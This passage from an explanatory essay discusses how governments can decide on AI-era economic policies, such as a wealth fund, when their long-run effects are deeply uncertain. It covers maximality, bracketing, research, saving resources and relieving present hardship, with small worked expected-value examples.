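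Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill are more confident. They think no reasonable assignment of probabilities would imply that work on AI risk saves as few as 0.001 lives per $100. DiGiovanni replies that they underestimate how such work could backfire. Greaves and MacAskill's claim is more convincing for work that blocks one well-understood route to disaster than for a broad reform whose effects depend on how several generations of politicians use it.

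An action that helps in most scenarios can still do more harm than good in expectation. If it gains 5 in nine out of ten equally likely scenarios and loses 100 in the tenth, its expected value is −5.5. *A case for ignoring unawareness*, another essay from the competition, recommends giving more weight to simple and robust arguments. This is a sensible guard against clever speculation, but the record of forecasting covers decades at most, so it cannot show that simple arguments are a good guide to effects centuries away.

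Elliott Thornley's essay shows how to rule out some options without settling the probabilities. Suppose one policy gains 100 if centralised institutions turn out well and loses 100 if they turn out badly, a second does the reverse, and a third loses 10 either way. If the probability that the institutions turn out well could be anywhere from 30% to 95%, maximality permits the third policy, because neither of the others beats it at every probability in that range. But tossing a coin to choose between the first two has an expected value of 0 at every probability, which is better than −10. Governments could discard policies like the third but would still have no way to choose between the first two. A judge objected that being best at one probability is weak support for a policy that looks terrible at another.

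### Learning more and keeping options open

When people don't know what to do, Vinding suggests studying the question and saving resources for later. Research could settle the case of the wealth fund if it raised the lowest reasonable value of p above 50%. For example, a study of how governments have treated existing funds might narrow the range for p to 55–95%. The expected value would then lie between 10 and 90, and the government could go ahead.

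The earlier calculation in favour of waiting assumed that the government knew the odds and would learn which kind of disruption it faced. Much of the uncertainty here concerns events that may be centuries away, so ten years of study might hardly reduce it. New research can also reveal dangers that nobody had considered, which would widen the range of possible outcomes to consider.

Building capacity has unknown long-run effects too. A civil service that can redesign any benefit scheme within months would be just as useful to a later government that wanted to cut off its opponents' benefits. Research on how AI could weaken courts and parliaments would help people defend them, but it would also help a would-be autocrat decide where to start. If better institutions made a country more powerful, its rivals might speed up their own AI programmes in response.

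Saving money has similar risks. In the EA Forum discussion *Andreas Mogensen's “Maximal Cluelessness”*, one commenter points out that someone who accumulates resources indefinitely is more likely to become a target for groups with military and political power. Such a group might seize money saved for the people of 2100 and use it to fund a coup in 2050.

The same doubts apply to doing nothing, since leaving a civil service weak also has unknown effects over the centuries. Keeping options open is easier to defend over 10 or 20 years, when people can see who controls the resources and whether the options still exist.

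### Relieving hardship now

Governments also have reasons to act that don't depend on the distant future. A family that has lost its income needs money for food and rent this month, and that need is no less serious because helping them will also have unknown effects in the 22nd century. The MIT OpenCourseWare notes similarly argue, in reply to Lenman, that saving someone matters just as much when the act might also affect many other people.

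In 2025, Sylvester Kollin and colleagues examined bracketing, a more systematic version of this idea. Under bracketing, people base decisions on the consequences they can assess and set aside those they are clueless about. One of the winning essays in the competition defends a version that starts with individuals. If an act is better for some people, and nobody can say whether it is better or worse for anyone else, the decision should be based on the interests of the first group.

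Aldred reports that the judges doubted this would give much guidance. Donating to the Against Malaria Foundation, for example, may be good for some people in the far future and bad for others, with no way to tell whether the first group gains more than the second loses. Counting only people alive today would avoid that difficulty, but would need a separate argument for ignoring everyone born later.

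A near-term duty can also lose to the long-run effects if they keep even a modest weight. Suppose the wealth fund's dividends do 5 units of good by relieving hardship over the next ten years, and the government gives its long-run effects a weight of w. In the worst case, the total is

5 − 40w,

which is positive only if w is below one eighth. A government that cares at least an eighth as much about the fund's long-run effects as about present hardship still can't say that the fund is better under every reasonable assignment.

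Reasons of this kind support emergency payments, wage insurance and faster unemployment benefits, whose results people can check within a few years. They offer much less support for a constitutional clause meant to protect human influence in 2300, unless it also protects people who are alive now. Independent courts, for example, can stop an official from cutting off a critic's income this year, which is a good reason to fund them whatever their effect on politics in later centuries.
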